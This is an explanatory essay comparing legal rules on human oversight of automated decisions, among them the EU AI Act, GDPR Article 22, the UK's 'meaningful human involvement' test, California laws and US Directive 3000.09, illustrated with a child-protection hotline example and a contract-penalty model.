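The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it. Its oversight rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They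 must also be able to stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias.

Article 14 is therefore mostly about the oversight that the provider makes possible. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a standard for how often an overseer should catch errors.

Article 14 sets the number of overseers for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a street camera. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

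These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Technical standards and some of the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards would not change them.

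Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a supplier can't take a system out of the high-risk class by putting a person between it and the decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. This applies whether or not the reviewer can in fact overturn the output.

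A provider can still claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents into folders. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does not qualify, because the Commission considers its role decisive. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

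The exemption may be too broad for software that summarises. The Commission's examples include a tool that turns an interview with a benefits claimant into a summary on which an official will base the decision. The tool is exempt if the official is present and able to check the summary. But an omission from the summary can change the outcome of a case, and an official who is able to check the summary may not do so.

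### The hotline under the AI Act

If the hotline county were in the EU, it would first have to find out whether its tool was high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and child protection does not fit it neatly. The list includes systems that evaluate emergency calls, but the Commission suggests this means requests for immediate relief, so calls that the hotline team has until noon to handle may not qualify. Another entry covers predictions of who will become a victim of crime, but only when police or other law enforcement bodies, or someone acting on their behalf, use them. A third covers eligibility for public benefits and services, but an investigation does not obviously count as either.

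Suppose a court decides that the tool is high-risk anyway, perhaps because some families are offered voluntary services instead. The provider would have to disclose, as a limit of the system, that the inputs stop at last week's records. The supervisor would need the power to set aside the score of 4, and enough training to know when it might be out of date. A county would struggle to show that it had given supervisors this authority if it disciplined them for departing from scores, as naviHealth allegedly disciplined staff who departed from nH Predict's estimates.

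The county could meet all these duties and still fail the child. If a well-trained supervisor with full authority hears about the new adult and closes the call without asking who that adult is, the Act's oversight rules may have worked as intended. Article 86 would then entitle anyone the decision significantly affects to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation would give the family part of what accountability requires, but Article 86 doesn't oblige the county to discipline anyone or change its procedures.

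The family might also have to wait, because a high-risk system already in use when the duties start is generally exempt until somebody significantly changes its design. Public authorities must eventually comply, but the Commission gives their deadline as 2 August 2030.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

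Baum and Laux point out that many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who can correct the system. European data-protection authorities have tried to narrow this gap in their guidance on Article 22. They do not count a token gesture as human involvement, and they expect the person to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

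In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The case involved someone who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, supplied the lender with a score. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied a probability of repayment and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's step had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have used Article 22 against the agency, and the lender might not have been able to explain the score.

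Under the ruling, an organisation's actual behaviour matters more than its chart of who decides. But the Court did not say how much influence a score must have before a decision draws "strongly" on it, and a high rate of agreement between the two isn't enough to show that it does. A careful loan officer might agree with the score 95 times in 100 because both reflect the same unpaid debts. A more informative test would be how often the decision would change if only the score were different. In the Colorado trial, a high score hardly raised a child's chance of being investigated, so it would be hard to argue that those teams drew strongly on it.

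In February 2025 the Court also held that people subject to automated decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. Article 22 itself may change, since the Commission proposed in November 2025 letting organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

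The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why such rules fall short in practice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about automated systems, the people who oversee them and how the two interact, but does not offer a legal interpretation. One of these assumptions is that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is acting on its own and to arrange oversight accordingly.

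Overseers may lack authority in practice even when the rules grant it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, which is the power Article 14 requires, but they had too much work, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, but their targets rewarded the number of notices they issued.

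The EDPS also doubts that explanations reliably improve oversight. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did more harm when they came with simple, easily understood explanations. This is a problem for a law that relies on the overseer to interpret the output correctly, because an explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing.

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions, which is much stricter than any of the legal tests. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied did worse than the algorithm, although they had full power to override it. Regulators would probably have called these judges' involvement meaningful, even though it did not meet the EDPS's definition.

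### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Its new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

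The Act generally permits solely automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about these decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

The regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act and is under review because of it, describes involvement in more detail. Reviewers should not apply the system's recommendations routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it alongside the input data and any other relevant factors.

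If the hotline were in England, human involvement in the decision would have to go beyond the supervisor's signature to count as meaningful. A team that had read the caller's account, discussed the new adult and could send an investigator would clearly be meaningfully involved. A supervisor who signed 60 forms before noon after glancing at the scores probably would not, and the county would then have to give the family the safeguards for automated decisions. If the tool also used health records, the county would need a specific legal basis for deciding without meaningful human involvement.

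These safeguards suit a family that gets an unnecessary visit, because the parents know about it and can object. They protect an endangered child poorly when the team closes the call, because the child is unlikely to know that a decision was made or how to contest it, and the parent who could complain on the child's behalf may have brought the dangerous adult into the home.

Under this test, the special safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply once a person's involvement is meaningful, even if that person makes the decision worse. A county therefore has a reason to make its reviewers' involvement sound as meaningful as it can. The AI Act avoids this problem because adding a reviewer does not change whether a system is high-risk.

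### Clinicians, employers and commanders in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14, but some rules reserve particular decisions for people. Under a California law in force since January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer's software may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients.

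California already required a clinician to make such denials, but that requirement alone may not produce much judgement. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. The newer law is an improvement because it specifies what the clinician has to consider. It would probably not have applied to nH Predict, since federal law largely displaces state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

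In September 2026 California also adopted a law that bars employers from relying on AI alone to dismiss workers. An earlier bill on the subject, which the governor vetoed in October 2025, would have required employers who relied mainly on a system's output to have a person review it and gather other relevant information. A ban on relying on AI "alone" protects workers much less if a manager can satisfy it by forwarding the system's message.

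The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, has the most flexible wording. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each strike. The American government has explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that a commander can exercise judgement when deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then selects targets itself. The directive also requires testing and training, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The word "appropriate" suits a directive that covers weapons ranging from missile defence to drones, but it gives outsiders little basis for showing that a commander exercised too little judgement.

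### What each rule tests

| Rule | Presence | Competence | Authority | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | An assigned overseer | Required, with training | Required | An explanation on request |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person in the decision, unless an exception applies | In guidance | In guidance | An explanation of an automated decision |
| UK Act | "Meaningful" involvement, or else safeguards | In guidance | In guidance | Information about an automated decision |
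| California health insurance law | A clinician makes the decision | A licence and knowledge of the clinical issue | Required | Written reasons for a denial |
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgement, not necessarily for each strike | Training for operators | Commanders and operators hold it | None owed to those affected |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a decision, though an average of 1.2 seconds would be hard to defend under any of them. California limits how long an insurer may take, which protects patients from delay but can hurry the clinician. A fixed minimum would be crude, since obvious cases need less time than difficult ones. But regulators could require organisations to record how long reviewers spend and how often they disagree with the system.

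California's insurance law comes closest to accountability as Bovens defines it. The insurer must explain a denial in writing, including the clinical reasons, and give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The patient can appeal to somebody outside the company. This works because one person makes the denial and the person it harms can be identified, which is often untrue of decisions that an AI agent spreads over hundreds of steps.

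A regulator can easily check whether an overseer is present and trained, but it is harder to check whether they can notice and correct errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) makes this point about Article 14. The article's test is whether a person can override the system, but an inspector mostly sees whether the organisation assigned and trained someone. An inspector could learn more from how the overseer handles planted errors, but none of the five rules explicitly requires such a test.

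### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks the problem is more basic than poor drafting. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. He argued that research gives little reason to believe people can do what any of these policies expect.

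The policies may therefore do harm. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide by itself can justify adopting it by promising that an official will check its decisions. The promise reassures the public without improving the algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the official can become a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that should fall on the agency and its supplier.

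Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that an algorithm belongs in that kind of decision at all, and give evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as planned. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The AI Act contains a weaker version. Before public bodies first use a high-risk system, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe their oversight arrangements, but they do not have to show that those arrangements work.

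To meet Green's standard, the hotline county would need something like an experiment in which its own staff reviewed old cases with some deliberately outdated scores. A supervisor's signature would not be enough. Evidence about children's safety would be harder to get without using the tool on real calls, so the county might need approval for a limited trial first. If Colorado's tool did reduce injuries, as its trial suggests, children would also have suffered from the delay while the county prepared its case. Even so, Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the tool, while existing rules mostly leave an overseer to make up for whatever the agency failed to check.

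### Could penalties make oversight real?

Contract penalties can also discourage empty promises of oversight. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models a provider that sells AI-produced work and promises to keep staff who can fix it when the AI fails. Customers can't see whether those staff are any good, but the provider can make its promise believable by agreeing to pay a penalty if the work fails. A provider with no real oversight would expect to pay too often to make the same offer. The model doesn't cover fines imposed by regulators.

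The penalty has to exceed the customer's loss, because the customer can't always prove what went wrong. Suppose a failure costs €100,000 and the customer could normally prove it half the time. If the human checkers use the same AI model that produced the work, they may share its mistakes, which makes failures harder to prove. If this lowers the chance of proof by a fifth, to 40 percent, the penalty must be at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 times the loss, or €250,000, for the customer to break even on average.

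Courts may refuse to enforce a penalty that large. English courts will enforce a penalty that exceeds the loss if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that courts would recognise human oversight as such an interest only if penalties were already helping customers to identify good providers. On this assumption, if courts enforce only compensation for the actual loss, no enforceable penalty is large enough to help customers tell good providers from bad ones, so courts see no interest to protect and continue to enforce only compensation. If people instead expect courts to enforce larger penalties, the market can settle on those penalties.

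Heavy penalties also have to be affordable. A company with €50,000 and no insurance cannot credibly promise to pay €250,000. In the model, if insurers withdraw cover for long enough, the market can fall into the trap and stay there after cover returns.

Bauer took the model's numbers from legal sources and earlier work, not from data on real contracts, and knows of no court that has yet recognised the interest the model depends on. The model would also help little in child protection, because if the county could prove only one in ten failures of oversight, the penalty would have to be ten times the loss. That is well above the limit of roughly four times the loss that the model uses for England.
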